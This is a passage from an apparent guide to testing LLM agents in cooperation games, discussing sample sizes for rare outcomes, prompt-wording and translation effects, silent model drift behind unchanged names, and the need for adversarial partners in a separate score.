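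Measuring rare events takes far more data than measuring averages. To estimate a forgiveness rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, a tester needs roughly 450 independent defections. A tester who does only a few runs can also easily miss the worst results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in *Business Arena* but lost money in one of its ten runs, and a random sample of five of those runs would miss the loss half the time.

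Prompt wording is another source of error, although its effects vary. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compared standard, moral and risk-based descriptions of the same prisoner's dilemma and recommends routine checks of this kind. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), describing a common-fund game as a community project didn't change the main pattern. Llama 3.3 70B remained highly cooperative, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to defect. That check used a single run, so it can't rule out smaller effects.

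Translated prompts can differ in more than language. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the effect of multiplying all the payoffs depended on the prompt's language. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the player's objective differently, so language alone may not be the cause. A tester should repeat the grouping with several wordings and trust only the groups that appear every time.

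A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 online model services every hour for more than four months by checking the probabilities they assigned to a single piece of text. It detected 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable, so the rate for closed models such as Claude may be different. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that tests for detecting whether one model has been swapped for another aren't designed to catch drift within a single named version. Since recording version names is not enough, a tester can run the same small set of situations before and after the evaluation and repeat the grouping if the responses have changed.

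Finally, a pool can contain several distinct groups and still lack the partners most likely to make an agent fail. None of the six models in the example usually forgives a defection, behaves erratically or tries to exploit the agent. Scripted strategies, models with hostile instructions and small open models trained against the agent can add these missing behaviors. Their results belong in a separate score, because including them would make the main average a worse estimate of how the agent will do with ordinary partners.
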